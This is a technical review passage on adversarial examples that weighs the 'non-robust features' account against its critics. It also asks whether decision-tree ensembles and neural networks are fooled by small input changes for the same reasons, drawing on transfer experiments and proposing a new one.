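A model can also be fragile because it relies on patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard image datasets contain such patterns. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize relying on them, even if people can't see them. This account doesn't depend on gradients, so it could apply to trees as well as networks.

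### Useful and robust features

A feature in this account need not be a single measurement such as a pixel. It is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues define the following terms:

- A feature is *ρ-useful* if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, where ρ is positive.
- It is *γ-robustly useful* if the average is still at least γ, also positive, after an attacker has changed each input within the budget to make y·f(x) as low as possible.
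- It is a *useful, non-robust feature* if it is useful but its average under attack is below zero.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" studies non-robust features using two Gaussian classes, and a made-up example shows why a learner might use such a feature. Suppose one feature, x1, averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. An independent feature, x2, averages −0.01 and +0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Either feature alone gives 84% accuracy, and both together give 92%. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x1 + 100·x2, which leaves a typical input only about 0.02 from the boundary. Ignoring x2 increases that distance to 1 but lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. In this example the vulnerability clearly comes from the data, because no classifier can be both robust and as accurate as possible.

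### Two experiments with altered training images

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took a network trained on adversarial examples, which should rely mainly on robust features. For each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that the robust network ignores should then be unrelated to the label, because they come from the random image. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

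| Training method and images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on altered images can therefore produce a fairly robust network, but the effect doesn't extend to larger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the network trained on the altered images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They suggest that the new network built non-robust features out of the supposedly robust images.

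The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images look unchanged and mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified ones.

One version used wrong labels chosen at random. Another gave every image the label of the class after its own on the list, so the robust features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The last column below shows how often the new network gave a test image this next-class label.

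| Network used to change the images | Wrong labels | Correct label | Next-class label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Ordinary | Next class | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Adversarially trained | Next class | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The network in the second row was trained only on mislabelled images, yet it labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the changes came from a robust network, the new network mostly learned the wrong labels, as expected if those changes contained no strong non-robust features.

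The random-label version probably overstates the effect. An attack can push a robust feature slightly towards the random label, which gives the new network a faint but robust clue to that label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such clues. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the next-class version avoids this problem, because a small change can't reverse a robust feature that points to the original class.

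In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objects that the new network may just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the result holds across different network designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it copies features instead, those features must predict the real labels, because otherwise they wouldn't help on the test images.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five medical datasets. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, compared with 50%. Some of this accuracy could again come from faint robust clues. Networks trained to resist attack were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images, but more accurate on most datasets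 when the images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded.

### Splits as features

A tree's features can be read directly from its splits, whereas a network's are hard to read from its weights. For example, the split "x2 > 0.6" is a function that outputs +1 or −1. A classifier made of boosted stumps takes the sign of a constant plus a weighted sum of such features, which is exactly the form that Ilyas and colleagues assume. In deeper trees, each leaf gives a feature that is 1 inside the leaf's box of input space and 0 outside.

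Leaving aside the rescaling, the usefulness of a single split is twice its accuracy minus one. Its robust usefulness is twice its accuracy under attack minus one. The ten-point example from Chen and colleagues' paper on robust trees then works out as follows:

| Split | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, on x2 | 80% | 0% | 0.6 | −1 |
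| Vertical, on x1 | 70% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Judged by usefulness alone, the horizontal split is better. Chen and colleagues themselves cite Ilyas and colleagues and call x1 a robust feature and x2 a non-robust one.

Strictly, "non-robust" describes a split, not the measurement it tests. A different threshold on x2 might be further from the points, making the split robust but less accurate. An ensemble with many non-robust splits can still resist attack if robust splits outvote them.

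### Two thresholds that agree on every digit

In the ten-point example, the learner has a reason to choose the fragile split because it is ten percentage points more accurate. On handwritten digits, a fragile split may have no such advantage. Suppose a certain pixel is white in 90% of 6s and 10% of 2s, and black in the rest. The splits "pixel above 0.01" and "pixel above 0.5" then give the same answer for every image. With equal numbers of each digit, both are 90% accurate and have a usefulness of 0.8.

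An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can't move a black or white pixel across 0.5, so the split at 0.5 keeps its usefulness of 0.8. With the threshold at 0.01, the attacker can brighten the pixel in every 2 where it is black, so the split gets all the 2s wrong. It still gets 90% of the 6s right, because a white pixel can't be darkened below 0.01. Accuracy falls to 45% and usefulness to −0.1. By the definition, "pixel above 0.01" is a useful, non-robust feature and "pixel above 0.5" is a robust one, although the two agree on every digit in the data.

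Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, makes this point in general terms and calls the definition vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features, and their existence can't explain why one model is fragile and another isn't. In the example with two thresholds, the difference comes from which threshold the learner chooses.

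Engstrom and colleagues have a partial answer. They accept that the definition is too broad, since it admits features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. But the next-class experiment would fail for such features, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label. The experiment succeeded, so the networks must have used non-robust features that were predictive on their own.

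Ilyas and colleagues also say that they never meant to blame the dataset alone, because a model may not learn every useful feature in the data. Their original paper illustrates this with a two-feature dataset that many classifiers separate perfectly. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

Barati and colleagues show how much a classifier's decision boundaries can depend on the learner. Their training set has two points, a negative example at 0 and a positive example at 1. They build maximum-margin classifiers from two families of polynomials that can represent exactly the same functions. With Bernstein polynomials, the only boundary is at 0.5, whatever the degree. The score oscillates between the two points when they use Chebyshev polynomials, and their formula puts the boundary nearest to the negative point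 at 0.146 for degree 3 and at 0.0024 for degree 31.

This weakens one inference from the experiment with altered images, because changing the data can fix a problem that the learner causes. Ilyas and colleagues made ordinary training more robust by changing only the data, which suggests that the data caused the fragility. But rounding every training pixel to black or white could also make trees more robust. A learner that splits at midpoints would then put all its thresholds at 0.5, even though the original fragility came from a split score that ignores distance.

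A better test is how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be robust. Chen and colleagues' robust splits did not reduce accuracy on the ten digits, so the fragile splits were not needed for accuracy there. The accuracy lost on HIGGS could be due to giving up features like x2 in the Gaussian example, or to a training method that missed a better model. Andriushchenko and Hein also report that their robust trees for digits, clothing and photographs consistently lost accuracy as they raised the perturbation budget used in training. So even if the fragile thresholds are unnecessary at small budgets, a model may have to give up useful features to resist larger perturbations.

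### Adversarial examples without useful features

Some adversarial examples carry no useful feature. Nakkiran designed an attack that makes one network predict the target class while ten others, trained the same way from different random weights, still predict the original class. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded against the first network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network predicted the target class in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

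Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks:

| Attack used to change the images | Correct label | Next-class label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new networks learned almost nothing about the correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a model's bugs won't remove those. They also argue that networks in the next-class experiment rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. That was true in their own experiment and in Nakkiran's standard L2 version, but in Nakkiran's standard L-infinity version the new network gave the next-class label more often than the correct one.

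Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common the two kinds are. They showed each adversarial example to four other networks trained in the same way as the one under attack, and counted the example as a bug of the attacked network if the other four barely changed their output. The smallest successful changes were much more likely to be bugs. At a budget of 1/255, about half of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed the group's output by less than 5% of the usual difference between the two classes, compared with only 0.1% at 8/255.

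This could matter for trees, because an exact search always finds the smallest change. Many of the distances it finds may reflect quirks of one ensemble, such as a thin box with the wrong label, even if larger changes would exploit real patterns. Crawford and colleagues tested only networks, but one could apply their measure to forests trained with different random seeds.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel. Each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Yet when Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 flipped almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

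A tree grown until it fits every training image would have a similar problem, though perhaps a less severe one. Two images of the same shade never differ by more than 0.2 in any pixel, so every test image is within 0.2 of a mislabelled training image whose label the tree has memorised. A stump trained on the same data would put its threshold near 0 and withstand changes of about 0.9, so the tree's fragility comes from overfitting.

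### Whether the features are real

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that non-robust features are useful in general. They made versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, two sets of small photographs, that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on each version with ordinary supervised learning and with three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. To test what each network had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to its output and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images.

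On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning and 0.074 with the method that matches altered copies. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

These results limit how general the features are, but they don't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition requires only that a feature predict the label. Training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. Trees learn from labels, so the results don't rule out that they use such patterns. A bigger obstacle for trees may be that the patterns networks use often look like noise spread over many pixels, while each split in a tree tests only one pixel.

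*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains the wrong-label result differently. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, which together distort the target feature a lot. On this view, a new network can learn from the mislabelled images because the changes contain traces of many useful features. Among toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Tree ensembles have no hidden units for features to share, so superposition in this sense can't explain their vulnerability.

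Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two accounts. In one toy dataset, 30 features have large values and 70 have small values, and adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 small ones. The dataset's design makes this unsurprising, since a fixed-size attack can easily overwhelm small features. The toy network also reconstructs its inputs instead of classifying them.

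*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats fragility as depending on both the model and the data. It found 2,140 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs that an adversarially trained network classified correctly and an ordinary one did not. Removing fine detail let the ordinary network get 31.8% of these right. Cropping 2% from the edges took about a third of the images out of this group, but others replaced them and its size hardly changed. The paper concludes that the problem doesn't lie in particular images. However, any two networks disagree on some images, and almost any alteration will correct some mistakes, so these results are weak evidence that non-robust features caused the errors.

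### A wrong-label experiment for trees

All of these wrong-label experiments used neural networks and images. A non-exhaustive literature search found none with trees or tabular data. The experiment would be simple to run on the 2s and 6s. One would train boosted trees, move each training image just across the decision boundary, swap its label, train a new ensemble on these relabeled images and test it on untouched digits.

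If badly placed thresholds are the main cause of fragility, the new ensemble should do worse than guessing on untouched digits. Suppose a pixel is black in every 2 and white in every 6, and the first model splits at 0.01. The attack raises the pixel to 0.011 in the 2s, which then get the label 6. The attacker has to change the 6s through other pixels, so they keep a value near 1 in this pixel and get the label 2. A split near 0.5 separates the swapped labels perfectly but gets every untouched digit wrong.

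The outcome could be different if a feature carries a small signal. Suppose x1 is −1 in one class and +1 in the other, x2 is −0.001 and +0.001 respectively, and the first model splits at x2 = 0. The attack flips the sign of x2, so x2 matches the new label while x1 still matches the original one. A new tree trained on this data classifies all the untouched inputs correctly if it splits on x2 and incorrectly if it splits on x1. Ordinary split scores rate both splits equally.

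High accuracy on unmodified inputs would therefore be good evidence that trees use predictive non-robust features. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the new trees might rely on the robust features instead, which also fit the swapped labels. Among the tabular datasets, webspam would be a good candidate for this test. If extreme values confine most pages to a small part of each feature's range, the real differences between spam and other pages could be as small as the changes an attacker makes.

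## Whether trees and networks are vulnerable for the same reason

The vulnerability of trees is evidence against an explanation of why networks are vulnerable only if both kinds of model fail for the same reason. But networks could be vulnerable because they are nearly linear, and trees because the scores used to choose their splits don't account for distance.

### One cause or several

Trees and networks have little in common in how they compute a score or how they learn, yet both classify digits accurately and mislabel them after tiny changes. The argument for a single cause is that it would be a coincidence if two unrelated faults produced the same weakness, so a shared fault, perhaps in the data, seems more likely.

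Two models can both have short adversarial distances for different reasons. Split scores that ignore distance, overfitting and careless rescaling can all bring a decision boundary close to the data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause, which affects short rule lists (trees that branch on one side only). If the first rule is "if feature 1 is present, predict negative", an attacker can turn any positive prediction negative by switching on feature 1. A network that spreads its decision over hundreds of features doesn't have this weakness.

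Goodfellow also gave several causes in a later paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016): imperfect training algorithms, the linear components of many models, and training sets too small to represent all possible inputs.

The fact that trees and networks are both vulnerable is stronger evidence for a shared cause if trees would be unlikely to be vulnerable without one. Suppose a shared cause would make trees certain to be vulnerable, and that without one they would still be vulnerable for other reasons with probability q. Observing vulnerable trees then favours a shared cause by a factor of 1/q. This factor is 10 if q is 0.1, but only 1.25 if q is 0.8, which is very weak evidence.

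In hindsight, it seems more reasonable to have expected tree ensembles to be vulnerable, because ordinary training rarely rewards a model for keeping its decision boundary away from the data. Before the experiments, some people might have thought this unlikely. Chen and colleagues note that because trees aren't smooth, one could expect them to be more robust than networks.

This missing reward may be a shared reason that nothing keeps the boundary away from the data, which would explain why training against worst-case changes helps both trees and networks. But the boundary could still come close for different reasons, a badly placed threshold in a tree and a steep slope in a network.

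### What each account predicted about trees

The same arithmetic can compare two particular explanations. The likelihood ratio is the probability that trees would be vulnerable if the first explanation is right, divided by that probability if the second is right. Someone who starts with even odds between the two should end up with odds equal to this ratio.

| Account | Prediction for ordinary trees | Effect if trees had been robust |
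|---|---|---|
| Linearity or gradient size, applied to all models | Robust | Support |
| Linearity, applied only to networks | None | None |
| Boundary proximity alone | None until someone measures the distance | None |
| Boundary proximity caused by split scores | Fragile where thresholds can land close to the data | A serious problem |
| Concentration of measure | Limited L2 distances, given many features and some errors | A problem only above the limit |
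| Non-robust features | Fragile if trees learn these features | A problem, unless trees don't learn them |

Suppose the probability that trees are fragile is 0.1 if the linearity hypothesis holds for all models, and 0.9 if the split-score account is correct. Observing fragile trees then favours the split-score account by 9 to 1. These numbers are made up, but any reasonable choice would also favour that account.

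The vulnerability of tree ensembles supports boundary proximity alone much less, because that account would have fitted robust trees just as well, with the boundary further away. If it gives vulnerable and robust trees a probability of 0.5 each, it predicts the result no better than a coin toss. The evidence then favors it over the unrestricted linearity hypothesis by 5 to 1, but favors the split-score account over it by 1.8 to 1.

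The feature account falls in between. If trees had turned out to be robust, its defenders could have said that splits on single pixels can't pick up faint patterns spread over a whole image. The account therefore deserves less credit for fitting the finding that trees are fragile. Ilyas and colleagues also proposed it three years after Kantchelian and colleagues had shown this fragility, so nobody used it to predict the result.

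We need an observation that can distinguish between the explanations that allow for vulnerable trees. Transfer is a natural candidate, since a shared cause in the data should often make the same changed input fool both trees and networks.

### Transfer between five kinds of model

Papernot and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST digits. They trained a convolutional network, a logistic regression model, a linear SVM, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same 50,000 images, then made adversarial examples for each model and counted how many the others misclassified.

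The attacks differed between models. They attacked the network, the logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier with the fast gradient sign method, using a perturbation size of 0.25. They attacked the SVM by moving images at right angles to the boundary, and the tree with the crude leaf-to-leaf search that Chen and colleagues later tested on the diabetes data.

| Examples made for | Tested on | Misclassified |
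|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.4% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.4% |
| Logistic regression | Majority vote of the five models | 44.1% |
| Network, SVM or nearest neighbour | Decision tree | 47.2% to 89.3% |
| Any of the other four models | Network | 0.8% to 38.3% |

At least 47% of the network's adversarial examples also fooled the tree, while at most 38% of the tree's examples fooled the network. The 47% figure looks like strong evidence for a shared cause.

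The size of the changes makes it much weaker. The changes made to attack the network, the logistic regression and the SVM averaged 11.5% in L1 size, compared with 1.05% for the tree, because the tree attack has no setting for making larger changes. If these are percentages of the largest possible change to 784 pixels, they correspond to L1 distances of about 90 and 8.

Chen and colleagues' boosted model for telling 2s from 6s has an average L1 adversarial distance of only 0.721. That is a different model on an easier task, but a change more than a hundred times as large would probably cross many of a tree's thresholds, regardless of which model the change was designed to fool. Without a test of random changes of the same size, we can't tell how much the direction of the change mattered. The rates also include images that the tree would have mislabelled without an attack.

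The difference in size could also explain why transfer was weaker between trees, since an example that barely crosses one tree's threshold could easily miss a slightly different threshold in another. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Transfer rates were above 94% between logistic regression models and at least 49% between networks, but examples made for one tree mainly fooled that tree. They suggest instead that trees resist transfer because they aren't differentiable.

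The decision tree was also the hardest of the five models for a network to imitate. Papernot and colleagues trained networks to copy each model, starting with 100 digits and repeatedly adding slightly altered versions labelled by the model being copied. The network copying the tree agreed with it on 63% of test digits, compared with 78% to 82% for the other four models. The tree was still easy to fool with examples made for other models.

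### Transfer without a shared cause

The 100-pixel models from earlier show how adversarial examples can transfer perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other. Brightening every pixel of the all-black image by 0.51 flips both the linear classifier and the stumps, whose thresholds are at 0.01. Brightening every pixel by 0.011 also flips the stumps, but it only moves the linear classifier's score from −10 to −9.78. The larger change fools both models for different reasons: the linear classifier sums many proportional effects, while the stumps have thresholds very close to black.

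Accurate models may also share adversarial examples because their boundaries are close together. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that Tramèr and colleagues found two models' boundaries to be closer, on average, to each other than to the data, measured in the same direction. Suppose that, in one direction, the first model's boundary is 2.0 away from an image and the second's is 2.3. A change of 2.1 in that direction fools only the first model, but a change of 2.5 fools both. Both models may have learned roughly where one digit ends and another begins, so they can share adversarial examples without sharing a flaw.

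Models can also be fragile for the same reason without sharing adversarial examples. Suppose x1 and x2 are both −1 in one class and +1 in the other. One linear classifier uses only x1 and another only x2. Both work the same way, but the best attack on the first changes only x1, so it leaves the second's score unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues give the general rule for linear classifiers. An L2 attack of size η aimed at a model with weights v lowers the margin of another model, with weights w, by

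η · ‖w‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and w. If the angle is 60°, the second model loses half as much margin as it would if the attack had been aimed at it. At 90°, it loses nothing.

Transfer is therefore informative only when the changes are small, and even then a failure to transfer doesn't prove that the causes are separate. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes its title question as largely unanswered. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) still called the reasons unknown, although it noted that non-robust features in the data would explain transfer between any two architectures.

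### Later transfer results with trees

*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) reported a high transfer rate from a network to a forest. The study trained a network to classify loan customers and searched for changes to their data that would reverse the network's decision. It then tested these changes on a forest of 100 trees, using only customers on whom the two models had agreed. Over 100 random seeds, 86.1% of the changes also reversed the forest's decision.

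However, these changes were meant to explain the network's decisions to customers. A useful explanation might name a factor that really matters for a loan, and any good model should respond to that factor. In that case, high transfer is a sign that both models learned something true about loans.

In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted adversarial examples made for a network better than SVMs and linear models did. The apparent contradiction with Papernot and colleagues' result for trees may arise because these examples were targeted, meaning they were made to produce a particular wrong label. According to the cyber security survey, Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between large image networks, but targeted ones rarely kept their intended label. A tree could therefore resist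 most targeted attacks and still be easy to fool into predicting some other wrong label.

Newer evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one from labelled examples in their input. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), adversarial examples made for one such network, TabICL, reduced a random forest's accuracy to 27.7% and XGBoost's to 56.7% on the WIDS dataset. These examples fooled the two tree models more often than examples made for other tree models did.

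That is evidence against the idea that trees fail only because of quirks in their own thresholds, since another tree model should then be the better source of adversarial examples. But transfer rates varied a lot, and the examples made for trees may have used smaller changes or been less well optimised. Like the digit results, these results don't show what happens at the smallest change that fools the original model.

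Hsu and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer between trees trained on the same data. They used an algorithm that lists a "Rashomon set", all the small trees that are nearly as good as the best one, judged by accuracy and size. They generated every allowed change that fooled the best tree and tested the other trees on the changed inputs. Trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed most from the best tree's tended to be the most accurate on its adversarial examples.

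Part of this follows from arithmetic. With two labels, a tree can correctly classify an input that fools the best tree only if the two trees disagree on it. In general, the difference between two trees' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can't exceed the share of those inputs on which they disagree. The experiment also shows that disagreement on ordinary inputs, which one can measure before any attack, predicts disagreement on attacked ones.

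This result counts against the idea that all good models of the same data must have the same weak spots. It doesn't rule out non-robust features, because a dataset may contain more predictive patterns than one small tree can use, and different trees may rely on different patterns. The trees also split on yes-or-no features, so an attack had to flip a feature rather than nudge a number across a nearby threshold. Boosted models with thousands of numerical splits may have more weak spots in common.

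### Superposition, a cause that trees can't have

If networks and trees are vulnerable for different reasons, networks may be vulnerable because of something that trees lack. One candidate is superposition, the overlap of features inside a network.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in a toy task where each input number is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A small version has four classes, one input number for each and only two hidden units, h1 = x1 − x3 and h2 = x2 − x4. The scores for classes 1 and 2 are h1 and h2. If the input is (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), class 1 wins by 0.6 to 0.5. The value of x3 should be irrelevant to the choice between classes 1 and 2, but raising it to 0.11 lowers the score for class 1 to 0.49, so the network picks class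 2 even though x1 is still the largest number.

The overlap also predicts that the most efficient L2 change from class 1 to class 2 points in the direction Wᵀ(u₂ − u₁), where W is the matrix that compresses the input and u₁ and u₂ are the weights that turn the hidden units into scores for classes 1 and 2. Gradient-based attacks closely matched this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed.

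Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer before the output had two dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the correlation even without a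 narrow layer.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and that no single explanation covers every case. Gorton and Lewis think it may be a primary cause in networks. They found signs of less superposition in adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a photograph classifier, but could not reduce it directly to test whether robustness improved.

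Vulnerable trees don't refute this stronger claim, because it is about networks. But if the claim is right, the common-cause argument fails, since the main cause in networks would be one that trees can't have. The transfer of attacks from networks to trees would then be puzzling. In the toy task, attacks rarely worked on networks with a different arrangement of features, so they shouldn't work well on a tree, which has no such arrangement. Gorton and Lewis could reply that the attacks contain traces of useful features, which trees might also use.

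### An experiment to separate the causes

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models using much of the right design, but they had only upper bounds on the distances for the network and didn't test transfer. Exact distances should be computable for a small ReLU network, because each unit is either on or off and an integer program can represent that choice much as it represents a split in a tree.

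A better experiment would have four steps:

1. Train several boosted models, forests and small ReLU networks on the same images with different random seeds, and keep those with nearly equal test error.
2. For images that all of them classify correctly, compute the exact smallest change that fools each model in the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.
3. Apply each change to the other models. In the norms other than L0, enlarge it without altering its direction until their labels flip as well.
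4. Repeat the third step with random changes and with changes borrowed from other images.

A useful measure of whether two models share a weakness is how far an input must move in an adversarial direction found on one model before the second model's label flips, divided by the second model's own adversarial distance. Suppose a boosted model has an adversarial distance of 0.05. If a direction found on a network flips its label at 0.06, the ratio is 1.2, and the two models are weak in almost the same direction. If the label flips only at 0.40, the ratio is 8. Counting how many of the smallest adversarial changes transfer would be too strict, because such a change only just crosses the boundary of the model it was made for, and even a nearly identical model might resist many of them.

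Ratios between trees and networks well below those for random changes would favour a shared cause in the data. If ratios were low among trees and among networks but high between the two groups, separate causes would be more likely. High ratios everywhere, even between networks that differ only in their random seed, would suggest that the smallest changes exploit quirks of individual models, as Crawford and colleagues found for many small attacks on networks. That would leave the question open, because models can be vulnerable for the same reason but in different directions.

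Low ratios would still be ambiguous if the trees' thresholds were so close to black and white that almost any change crossed them. One could repeat the test after moving each threshold to the middle of the widest nearby gap in the data. If small changes made for networks still fooled the adjusted trees, badly placed thresholds couldn't be the whole explanation. If the changes no longer fooled the trees but still transferred between networks, the original trees probably had a fault that the networks don't share.
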